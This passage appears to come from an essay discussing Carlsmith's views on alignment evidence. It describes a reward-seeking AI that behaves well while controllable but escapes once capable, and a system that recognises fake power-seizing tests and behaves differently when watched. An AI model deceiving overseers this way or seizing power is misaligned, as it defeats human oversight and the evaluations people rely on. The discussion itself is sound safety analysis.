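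One critical commenter thought such evidence should persuade few people. An AI that cares only about reward will behave well while people can control it, but stop once it is capable enough to escape. If a trustworthy AI and a reward-seeking one would both pass a test 99% of the time, a pass doesn't help tell them apart. Carlsmith thinks people who count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. That is right only for tests that a dangerous system would be more likely to fail than a safe one.

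Developers also can't reproduce every dangerous case safely. They can give an AI a fake opportunity to seize power, but a capable system may recognize the test. When it gets its first real opportunity, developers will have to rely on what they learned from safer cases. Carlsmith thinks this might work for moderately capable systems. He still calls relying on strange, poorly understood drives "extremely scary", and wants early AI systems to help find a way to build superintelligence without them.
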